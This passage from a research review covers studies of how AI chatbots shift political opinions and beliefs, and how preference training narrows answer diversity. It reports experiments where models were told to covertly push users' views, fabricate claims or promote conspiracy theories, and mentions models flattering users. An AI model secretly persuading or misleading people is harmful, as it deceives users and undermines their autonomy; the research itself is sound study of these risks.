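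- **Post-training.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with GPT-4o from August 2024.

Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company can therefore make its model more or less persuasive with an ordinary update, perhaps without meaning to.

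The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but accuracy fell. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using all the best techniques would move people by 15.9 points and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate.

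The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors are more likely a by-product of making so many claims quickly. If so, a rule against false statements would leave most of a model's persuasive power intact.

Elections are a harder test, since voters usually know a good deal about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people took part before the 2024 presidential election. The table compares people's voting intentions with those of participants whose model had argued for the rival:

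| Country | Candidate the model supported | Rise in intention to vote for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

Each figure combines a push towards one candidate with a push towards the other, so a single campaign using such a model should expect a smaller gain. The effects are still large compared with those of political advertising, which usually changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* suggests that the American effects were smaller because the long, heavily covered campaign had left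 voters with less to learn. This explanation would also fit a related experiment in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs, where support moved by more than ten points on a 100-point scale.

The model was again less persuasive when it avoided facts. In Canada, the model arguing for Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points from before the conversation to after it, but by only 2.5 points when instructed to avoid facts and evidence.

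In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. Vargiu and Nai think this may reflect imbalances in the models' knowledge. The AI model that rated accuracy could also account for part of the gap, because it sometimes penalised one-sidedness as well as falsehood. For example, it gave 20 out of 100 to a paragraph defending Trump's education policy, partly because it ignored critics. It penalised some praise of Harris too, giving zero to a paragraph about her transparency that it rated as heavily biased.

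### Why warnings worked in some experiments and failed in others

Evidence is mixed on whether people can protect themselves from an assistant's slant once they know about it. If they could, disclosure would solve much of the problem. Both the American procurement order and the FTC's proposal rely on the idea that people can protect themselves this way.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions moved less than those of participants who were not told.

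Warnings about political bias did make a chatbot less persuasive in conversations. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held beliefs that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, tried to talk each person out of one belief. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Trump, and Republicans with Nancy Pelosi.

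*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, using a warning that didn't mention parties. The warning explained that people can instruct models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may select evidence for one side. The model then argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which position the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

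| Experiment | Task | Warning | Reduction in the model's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing with autocomplete | The assistant is biased | None found |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Conversation about economics | Its data favour the other party | 23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Conversation about economics | The same, with details about Altman | 28% |
| Orchinik and Rand | Conversation about politics | Models may have motives and select evidence | 48% |

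The difference in task is the most plausible explanation. In a conversation, the user can see an opponent making a case and can argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. A person using autocomplete has no opponent. The words go into their own essay, and they feel in control of it. In Dolan's article, Williams-Ceci lists several ways writing could change a writer's opinion: people may adjust their views to fit what they have written, infer their views from it, or find the model's arguments easier to recall. None of these depends on trusting the model, so a warning that reduces trust may not stop them.

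The content of the warning may matter too. Telling people that a tool is biased gives them less reason to resist than telling them that it is trying to manipulate them or favours their political opponents. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the partisan warnings weakened persuasion more than a general note about biases that AI companies try to correct.

Chance is another possible explanation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues split 1,097 people among at least four groups, so they could have missed a reduction of a quarter but would have been more likely to detect a reduction of half. To settle the question, researchers could give everyone the same warning and then randomly assign them to write with a slanted model or talk to it.

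Even the warnings that worked left at least half of the effect in place. This helps explain why Lin and colleagues could sway voters who, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), knew the model would try to persuade them. The study had no comparison group of voters who didn't know, so we can't tell how much larger the effect would have been without that knowledge.

Some of the apparent protection may come from participants wanting to please the researchers. Someone who has just read that a model may try to manipulate them might be reluctant to report that they changed their mind. People might also stop noticing a warning that appears every time they open an assistant.

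A warning can also make people resist good arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison's model was told to be truthful and defended the consensus among economists. Among people who had firmly held a mistaken belief, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, but only 22.1% did so after the stronger warning. That warning also slightly reduced their trust in AI chatbots generally. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust, but they didn't test whether people could still learn from an accurate model. A useful warning would have to make people more sceptical of slanted answers than of sound ones, and none of these experiments shows that a warning can do this.

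### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most of these experiments, people were paid to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen, usually once. Outside an experiment, they might never raise it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore built their own assistant, with features such as web search and voice chat, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered one of three groups for eight weeks:

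- People in the first group had an assistant that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- People in the second group used the same assistant without the secret instruction.
- People in the third group also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a model that openly argued against their view.

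Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues used these figures to estimate the effect on a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the secret campaign by about 1, an estimate they couldn't distinguish from zero.

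The secret campaign failed largely because basic income rarely came up. Although participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, only a third of those with the secretly instructed assistant had seen it mention basic income after five weeks. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but by the end 40% of that group had never seen the subject mentioned. If the campaign had no effect on those people, it moved the rest by about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assistant's arguments were also weak by design, since it could mention basic income only in passing and at most once in a conversation.

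Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a company trying to persuade many people would have to do it openly, and users would notice. Their result is strong evidence against one fear, that a company could secretly win people over to a policy it favours by slipping it into chats about other things. Users soon noticed Grok's unprompted remarks about South Africa, which also suggests that this would be hard to do secretly.

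It is weaker evidence about a general political slant, because a model that leans left or right doesn't need to change the subject. Whenever a user asks about the voting age, abortion or taxes, they are already interested in the topic, and the slant can affect the whole answer. Slanted autocomplete has the same advantage, because it can make suggestions whenever someone writes about politics.

A smaller test within the same study compared slanted and balanced answers more directly. In the third week, before the main experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. At random, it either gave a more positive view of social media or set out the advantages and disadvantages. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, which suggests that the slant has a modest but real effect when people discuss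 the subject.

Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101, or about 60% of the original effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference lasted more than a month, based on whether the people who had moved most at first were still furthest from their original position. But when they compared the randomly assigned groups directly, the remaining difference was about a quarter of the original and not statistically significant.

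People who use a slanted assistant every day might be influenced again before the previous effect fades, so small effects could add up. Velez and colleagues saw no sign of this in their weekly surveys, but participants encountered the secret arguments only two or three times on average. A better test would be to give people either a slanted or a balanced assistant for several months and measure their opinions on the political questions they chose to ask.

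## Experiments with balanced, opposing and corrective assistants

An assistant that gives both sides may sway its users less than a slanted one, but it isn't necessarily better for them. Someone who holds a false belief is better off if the assistant corrects it. On a question of values, users might benefit from understanding their opponents better, or from forming an opinion they would still hold after hearing the other arguments. Researchers have measured all of these effects, though mostly in separate experiments.

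### Chatbots that agree, disagree or give both sides

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each student talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5. The balanced one answered every point with one argument for the student's view and one against it, the opposing one always disagreed, and the reinforcing one always agreed.

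| Chatbot | Students | Changed their opinion | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) | 5.49 |
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) | 5.17 |

The groups were too small to support strong conclusions. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and it would not have been if one fewer student in the opposing group had changed their mind. That difference was 28 percentage points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 53. A third of the students whose chatbot agreed with everything they said also changed their opinion, so some of the changes were probably ordinary wavering. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, and there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

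The students' question also has no agreed answer, so nobody can say whether the 16 who changed their minds ended up with better opinions. The result on trust is firmer. Students trusted the balanced chatbot almost one point more than the opposing one, which suggests that a company would lose some of its users' trust if it made its assistant argue with them.

### Arguing with an AI that takes the other side

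Mill thought people should hear objections from someone who argues them in earnest. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, came close to testing this on 527 American Democrats and Republicans. Most of them argued with GPT-5.1 about an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. The model always took the opposite side, so people told to defend their own opinion heard the case against it, while those told to play devil's advocate heard the case for what they already believed.

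Arguing for one's own side reduced polarisation more than playing devil's advocate. Participants who argued for their own side moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side on the issue, and the gap between their ratings of people who agreed with them and people who didn't shrank by 0.21 more. Zhu and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because classroom debates seem to open students' minds by making them argue against their own views. The most likely explanation is that the model made a better case for the other side than most participants could. The devil's advocates had to come up with that case themselves while the model argued fluently for what they already believed, and about 17% of them never argued the side they had been given.

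The effect on feelings towards opponents didn't last. Two weeks later, the gap in ratings had widened again. But the second session used a new issue, so people may still have felt warmer towards their opponents on the first one. Between the two sessions, the devil's advocates became slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives, but Zhu and colleagues had not planned that analysis, and its comparison group had only ten people.

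It is also unclear how much the AI contributed. Only 58 participants wrote an essay without it, and across all conditions the AI did not reduce polarisation significantly more than the essay did. Among people defending their own opinion, those who argued with the model moved further towards the other side than the essay writers, but their support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay writers'. The experiment supports hearing an opponent, but no group received a balanced summary, so it does not show that an opponent works better than an answer presenting several views.

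### Deliberative polls as a standard for influence

If a conversation changes someone's mind about taxes, researchers can't mark the new opinion right or wrong. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging the influence by comparing it with that of a process people already consider fair, the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again.

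Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for treating deliberative polling as a standard of legitimate influence. People of different parties can accept the procedure without first agreeing on where opinion should end up. Participants learn facts and meet opponents, so their new opinions are better informed. Those who change their minds do so for reasons they accept themselves, which respects their autonomy. If talking to a model moves opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, that is some evidence that the model's influence is acceptable too.

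The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned chatbots, including whether they should draw on perspectives from the user's own country, and the rest covered voting, energy, taxes and benefits. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, such as GPT-5 or Grok 4, without telling the models to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals, and the others discussed travel.

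Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and those about chatbots, but absent among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated some much more compelling than others.

However, the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, and the conversations did not bring them closer. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that models tell people what they want to hear more often than a stranger with opposing politics would. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their model reduced polarisation when it had to argue against the user.

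The benchmark's main weakness is that it justifies its standard by the process of deliberation but tests only the outcome. A model that told everyone the poll results might do very well, although its users would not have deliberated. Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models towards the benchmark, partly because two processes can move opinion the same way through very different mechanisms. They also concede that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that a model with newer or better information could rightly move people in the opposite direction from an old poll.

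### Using AI to write a group's common position

An AI can also help people deliberate with one another. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second predicts how strongly the members would endorse each one. The members then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

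The study involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of ways to scale up deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, and the revised drafts gave minority opinions somewhat more weight.

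The result is a single answer, but its content comes from the people it represents, not from a developer or a government. That makes it an alternative to both an official view and a list of perspectives, at least for groups that need to act together. It is less suitable for someone who wants to understand a dispute, because leaving out whatever divides the group helps a statement win endorsement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a related objection from Volpe, a critic who points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Pol.is, an older system, has people vote on one another's opinions and then maps where they disagree.

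Later work has faced the problem of getting people to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This saves participants effort, but they no longer meet opponents themselves, and those meetings may be what reduces polarisation.

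### Correcting conspiracy beliefs with a single answer

The best evidence for giving one answer comes from studying people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) return to an experiment they published in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a model then argued that it was false by answering their reasons. Belief fell by about one standard deviation, far more than earlier corrections usually achieved.

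Psychologists had often assumed that such beliefs meet emotional or social needs and so don't respond to evidence. To find out why the AI succeeded, Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,290 people and changed one feature at a time:

| Version | Average fall in belief (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
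| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the original. The groups were too small to reliably detect a difference unless it was more than half the size of the original effect. Even so, most of the effect seems to have come from the evidence. In a second experiment with 903 people, a conversation about the theory lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the person's reasons by 11.8, and a conversation about an unrelated subject by 1.4. The correction usually weakened beliefs without reversing them. Of the people who began by thinking their theory was more likely true than false, 23% thought it was more likely false after the conversation.

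Old conspiracy theories are easier to answer than new ones because investigators have had years to collect evidence. To test new ones, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more after a conversation with a model about the theory than after an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 points more than after reading a list of the known facts. A single tailored message works nearly as well as a conversation, so the list probably did worse because it was the same for everyone and didn't answer each reader's own reasons.

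Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts and more often pointed out that missing information is not proof of a plot. An assistant can therefore give one well-supported answer even when that answer is that nobody knows yet. The evidence that these conversations affect beliefs about later events is mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less inclined to suspect a cover-up when a second attempt followed two months later, but the conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

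### The same method in the service of falsehoods

A model that can argue people out of a false belief may be equally able to argue them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told a model to argue for or against the theory, and in most versions allowed it to lie.

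| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, participants thought the model promoting the theory was about as unbiased as the one debunking it, and they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger. They could not practically check dozens of claims during a conversation.

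Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead people by about two-thirds and left its ability to correct them nearly intact. This was partly because it sometimes began by collecting true facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even without this instruction, and belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to the version meant to raise it. But a chatbot can still mislead people when each sentence is accurate, as Wise and colleagues had shown with chatbots that discussed defence spending. Even the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations raised belief in the theories.

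These results mean that if an AI system gives only one answer, users gain or lose depending on who chooses it, and they won't be able to tell which is happening. Hearing the other side did help participants in the first experiment. In a second conversation afterward, they were told that the model had misled them and were given rebuttals of its false claims, and their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. Another company's model could do the same for someone misled by their usual assistant, if they thought to ask it and its developer had not chosen the same falsehood.

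### What false balance does to readers

Always presenting both sides could protect people from a single mistaken answer, but experience in journalism shows that it can also mislead them. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) explain in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* that balance reduces bias only if equally strong evidence supports the two positions. The standard example of false balance is climate change coverage, which for years paired a scientist with a denier although about 97% of climate scientists agreed that people were warming the planet.

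False balance can mislead even readers who have the correct figures. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a statement. Some also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists and were worse at telling settled issues from divided ones. On the settled issues, they were about a third less likely to see a consensus, according to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*. Koehler mainly asked participants what they thought the experts believed, which is not always what the participants themselves believed.

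Northwestern University (2022) describes experiments by Megan Imundo and David Rapp, who found that reading a climate denier's argument made people think experts agreed less, even when they also read the consensus view. A statement about the weight of the evidence, shown after the arguments, removed the effect. Koehler's figures did not remove it, perhaps because they appeared in a table without comment, while Imundo and Rapp's readers saw an explicit conclusion last.

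Schmid and colleagues used a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. They found no sign that viewers were better protected when scientists outnumbered deniers five to one than when the numbers were equal. A short explanation of false balance before the debate did reduce the harm, as a similar warning did for climate articles in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. OpenAI's policy is to give each view space according to its support, but if readers don't treat five guests against one as a sign of where the evidence lies, they may not notice that one view got a longer paragraph. Stating which view the evidence favours is probably safer.

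A government's position can be poorly supported. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a medical review, criticises news reports from September 2025 that presented President Trump's warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. An assistant required to follow the official view would have given only the warnings, which is worse than presenting both sides as equal.

There is much less research on false balance in AI answers. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, found that three small open models did not switch to false balance when a user expressed doubt about climate change, vaccines or evolution. On climate change, a Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. But the same model's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker, and it stated the basic facts about climate change less firmly over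 five increasingly sceptical messages. Cheon mainly counted certain kinds of wording, and these models are far smaller than the ones most people use.

An earlier audit of seven chatbots, *Just Asking Questions* (2025), found that they generally answered conspiracy theories with facts, though Gemini 1.5 Flash often declined to respond. Neither study measured the effect on readers. No one has tested whether two-sided answers about wars of conquest, like Gemini's, make conquest seem more acceptable.

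### The comparison nobody has run

For settled facts, the evidence favours a single answer that addresses the user's reasons for doubt. If the model also describes the rejected view, it should say plainly how little evidence supports that view. Where the facts are disputed, the news experiments suggest giving the competing positions with a clear statement of the evidence for each. That advice is an extrapolation, because most of those experiments used subjects on which scientists agree.

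On questions of values, the main evidence for plural answers is that people on both sides approve of them and, in one small study, trusted a balanced chatbot. Some evidence suggests that arguing with an opponent reduces hostility for a while. These findings don't show that people understand a question like abortion or the voting age better after reading a plural answer than after reading one good argument.

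The experiments can't settle whether assistants should give one answer or several because they rarely compare the two. None of the conspiracy experiments included an assistant that gave the best case for the theory alongside the case against it. Song and colleagues included a balanced chatbot, but they measured whether opinions changed, not whether they improved. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) want assistants to show several AI characters with different opinions side by side, and they acknowledge that researchers mostly evaluate such systems with automated scores or expert ratings instead of testing them with users.

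A direct test would randomly give people a single answer, a plural answer, or a plural answer that states the weight of the evidence. It would use at least one question of each type, such as whether vaccines cause autism, whether voting at 16 builds a lasting habit, and whether 16-year-olds deserve the vote. A month later, the researchers would check what people believed, how well they could defend it, and whether they could describe the opposing view in terms its supporters would accept. If Mill was right about dead dogma, people who read both sides should defend their beliefs better, even on vaccines. Research on false balance predicts that some of them would also be less likely to hold the correct belief.

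## How training narrows the range of answers and how it can be widened

The usual method of training an assistant on people's ratings tends to reduce the variety of its answers, even when the company wants it to present many perspectives. The most popular answer becomes far more common than its popularity would justify, and answers that a minority of raters prefer become rare.

### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% answer

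Suppose a developer is training a model to say whether the voting age should come down to 16. At first the model says "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. Raters compare one answer of each kind, and 60% of them prefer "yes". Training then has two more steps:

1. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. "Yes" gets a slightly higher score than "no".
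2. The developer trains the assistant to earn the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

Without the penalty, the assistant would earn most by always saying "yes", since "yes" always scores higher. Only the penalty keeps "no" alive, and developers usually set it low. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where this training ends up. For two answers, their result amounts to

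$$\frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{no})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{yes})}{\pi_0(\text{no})} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, $p$ is the share of raters who prefer "yes", and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. In the example the first fraction is 1 and the second is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Everything then depends on the power to which training raises 1.5:

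| Penalty $\beta$ | Power | How often the trained model says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 100 | Almost always |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set the weight on the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the starting model, between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, if 60% of raters prefer "yes" and 40% prefer "no", the trained model says "no" less than 2% of the time. Even if the starting model had said "no" nine times in ten, the trained model would still say "yes" about 86% of the time.

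The formula describes training that runs to completion, which real training may not do. It also assumes that all raters judge answers by the same underlying preferences, an assumption that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies in the standard reward model. If they do, a rater who disagrees with the majority has probably made a mistake, and it makes sense to favour the majority. Some disagreement is error. In one widely used set of ratings, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues cite work attributing much of that to random noise. But the reward model can't distinguish a careless rater from one who opposes votes at 16.

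If raters can choose an answer that gives both cases, it may beat the one-sided ones. In the PARETO ratings, GPT-5.4's balanced answers did better across the two political sides than its one-sided answers, which the opposing side disliked. Training on those ratings would favour the balanced answer. But the trained model would still give nearly the same answer every time, so almost no one would see any position left out of that answer.

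### How much variety post-training removes

Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions, both before and after post-training, with people's answers. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of proportions match and grows as they diverge.

| Model | Distance from US answers, before → after | Distance from Japanese answers, before → after |
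|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

Post-training moved every model in the table further from both populations. The study's one exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, and the researchers could not confirm that its two versions were a matched pair. The models also became more likely to concentrate their answers on a few options. A model that answered almost at random would look fairly close to a divided population, so these results are better evidence that the models lost variety than that they understood public opinion before post-training.

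Averaged ratings are only part of the cause, because training a model to imitate examples can also narrow its answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed OLMo 3 through each stage of post-training, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much they differed in meaning. One version first learned to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two other AI models, which removed 62% of the original variety before any preference training. A second version, which went on to learn from a wider range of sources, had lost 38% by the end of its imitation stage and lost another 23% in preference training. Both versions ended with little more than a third of their original variety.

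On prompts from PRISM, a dataset about contested values, the first version lost 78% of its variety. A third version, which skipped both stages, kept 93% of its variety on average. But it solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, while the first version solved 93%. Developers therefore can't simply leave these stages out to restore variety.

### Whether the variety moves inside the answer

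In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that such measurements exaggerate the loss. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to Llama 2, five times each, before and after post-training. The original model mostly answered "yes" or "no", and its answer often changed from one run to the next. The post-trained model much more often presented both sides, in answers about eleven times as long. Its answers were more alike (lower distributional pluralism), but each covered more of the debate (higher Overton pluralism).

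Lake and colleagues also checked whether post-training had removed useful material. The original model's answers that contained something the post-trained model omitted tended to be unhelpful. This evidence is weaker for political questions, because the results they plot come from 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for advice, and GPT-4 judged both what was missing and whether it was helpful.

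The method Karouzos and colleagues used would record a collapse if all 16 answers to a question about abortion gave the same fair summary of both sides, even though no major position had disappeared. They acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives a model has lost. On six tasks with checkable answers, they found that some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes and the rest was narrowing among correct answers. Answers to questions of values can't be checked this way, so nobody can separate the loss on PRISM into the same two parts.

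The audits of political balance suggest that Lake and colleagues are partly right. Current models can include several positions in one answer, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that single answers still left out most of the views people held.

### Whether different models give the same answers

Different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests, so users may not find much variety by comparing them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, like writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. It scored the similarity of the answers, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some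 of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

The cause is unclear, since companies keep their training data secret. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources or train on text that other models wrote. They also collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers. Reward models, whose scores guide training, predicted these ratings less well where people disagreed, which is where variety matters most.

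Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look alike. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed that level two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

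Neither study included human answers for comparison. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 81% of the metaphors compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected AI had written most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that better instructions can help. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. These were mostly creative tasks, and models may differ more from one another on political and moral questions. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, eight models together covered far more of people's views than any one of them did.

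### Changing what training rewards

The most direct remedy is to change the formula. The penalty both keeps the assistant close to the starting model and preserves variety. Slocum and colleagues separated these effects by adding a second setting, $\alpha$, that controls only variety. The power in the formula becomes $1/\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 1$ and a neutral starting model, 60% support for "yes" leads the model to say "yes" 60% of the time. In practice, quality fell as $\alpha$ approached 1, and a middle setting worked best. At $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, the model would still say "yes" 88% of the time. The developer still decides whose proportions the model copies, because it chooses $\alpha$ and recruits the raters.

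Another approach keeps groups of raters separate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest predicting each rater's score individually and combining the scores using a stated rule. The rule could maximise the average score, which favours large groups, or the score of the least satisfied person, which favours answers that everyone can tolerate. Choosing the rule still requires a value judgement, but stating the rule makes that judgement visible. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that a method can take account of diverse raters throughout training and still end with one preferred answer.

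Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward the model for covering several perspectives in one answer. Their method, OP-GRPO, starts from a dataset of everyday moral situations, each with at least five reference perspectives. The model lists the perspectives it can think of and then writes a summary for the user. A program pairs each listed perspective with at most one reference, so that a single vague sentence can't count as several views. The reward for each answer has three parts:

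$$\text{reward} = w_1 C + w_2 U + F.$$

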